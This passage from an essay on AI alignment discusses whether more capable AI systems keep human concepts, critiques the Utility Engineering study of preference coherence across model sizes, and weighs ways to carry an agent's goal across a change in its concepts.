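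The quantum example is deliberately extreme. Any realistic system needs abstractions, so the practical question is which ones it will use. A commenter who rejects the hypothesis believes that any model with much smaller prediction errors than ours must use very different concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that the answer depends on the kind of concept. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics, but their concept of a dog has hardly changed. The essay therefore expects that greater ability will probably make a system's theoretical concepts alien, but won't do the same to its concept of a dog once it can reliably recognise dogs by the features people use.

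That seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's guess about electrons, but the two are compatible if the old theory's variables can still be identified in the new one, as Galileo's constant acceleration can be in Newton's theory for objects near the ground. No experiment has tested any of this on a system far better than people at understanding the world in general. Hong and colleagues' ratings show no clear trend for emotion, which partly fits Yudkowsky's ordering, but this could equally be because the models have no bodies.

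Yudkowsky suspects that more of the dispute is about whether current training methods can reliably direct an AI towards any chosen goal, even when the AI has a suitable concept, than about concepts themselves. Wentworth doubts that they disagree much about this, because he doesn't expect such training to work either. So even if a concept survives, someone still has to connect the agent's goal to it.

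### Preferences across model sizes

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about how goals change with scale. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated each question to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

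They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single scale of utility. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and variances of 1, for example, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. The more closely these predictions match the actual choices, the more coherent the preferences are.

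Larger models had firmer preferences that fitted a utility scale better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow, and report that the utilities of different models become more alike.

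The method does not rule out more ordinary explanations. It averages a model's answers over both orders of the options, so a model that answers "A" each time looks indifferent. Some of the apparent indifference of small models may therefore come from trouble with the question format. Mazeika and colleagues relate the decline in cycles to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so skill with lettered options could both raise a model's MMLU score and reduce its cycles. A model's stated preferences also may not match its actions. And models that learn from much the same text and receive similar training as assistants could give similar answers whatever happens to their concepts.

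Coherence is also the wrong thing to measure for an agent whose concepts change, because a model's preferences can be perfectly consistent before and after it grows but favor entirely different things. Agreement between models is a more relevant measure, but all the outcomes are sentences in a human language, which two models may interpret differently. For example, both may prefer that forests survive but disagree about whether a plantation of identical engineered trees counts as a forest. A better test would use outcomes that fit some possible meanings of a word but not others, and check whether models of different sizes classify them the same way.

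### Ways to carry a goal across the change

One proposal is to tie goals to natural latents. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes to learn enough about abstraction to make interpretability reliable, then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search towards that target. The theorems on natural latents partly support this, because an agent that fully explains how the old parts of its world depend on each other can still work out an old natural latent. For example, if the programmers define temperature in the temperature goal by what distant parts of a gas have in common, and not by the movement of atoms, the definition still works in a quantum model.

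This protects only goals about natural latents, and only in agents whose explanations are complete. It doesn't help with ghosts, and it is unclear how much it helps with human values. It also wouldn't have preserved the row goal, because the agent in the grid kept only what it needed for its other tasks.

Another approach is to require the agent to keep a translation to its old variables, which takes memory. In the grid, an agent needs five signals to hit its target every time. If it must also recognise row 1, it needs ten, because it has to separate the row-1 cell in each column from the other three. With only five signals, an agent that must always recognise row 1 can hit its target at most 99.15% of the time. The loss is small because actions that rely on rows fail only 1% of the time. If they failed 19% of the time, the best success rate would be about 84%. The pressure to drop an old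 concept therefore grows with the new concept's advantage over it.

A translation also has to be correct where people can't check it, which is the difficulty with the SmartVault. De Blanc's method works without human labels, but only for small models with fixed sensors.

When one of people's concepts splits, the agent could also ask them what they meant. In the four-cell corridor, the right end was also the cell three steps from the left end. In the five-cell corridor these are different cells, and only the person who set the goal can say which one matters. Asking can help even when the new concept refines the old one. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, long before chemists distinguished them. An agent told to collect jade can preserve its goal exactly by collecting both, but its owner might want only one after learning the difference.

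De Blanc's map suggests when an agent should ask people about its goal. If a new state could correspond to several old states with different utilities, the old goal doesn't determine the new state's utility. The middle cell is an example for an agent that values the left half of the corridor. An agent could also compute several translations and ask whenever two that fit equally well disagree. But people can answer only if they understand the case, and an agent that presents it badly may get the kind of answer that the pictures without the genocide produced.

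The agent also has to ask before it switches to columns, unless it can look again afterwards. Once it has switched, it no longer knows which row it is in, so an answer alone won't help. Before the switch, it can work out that row 1 will have a probability of 1/4 whichever column it sees, and ask whether to set aside some memory for rows.
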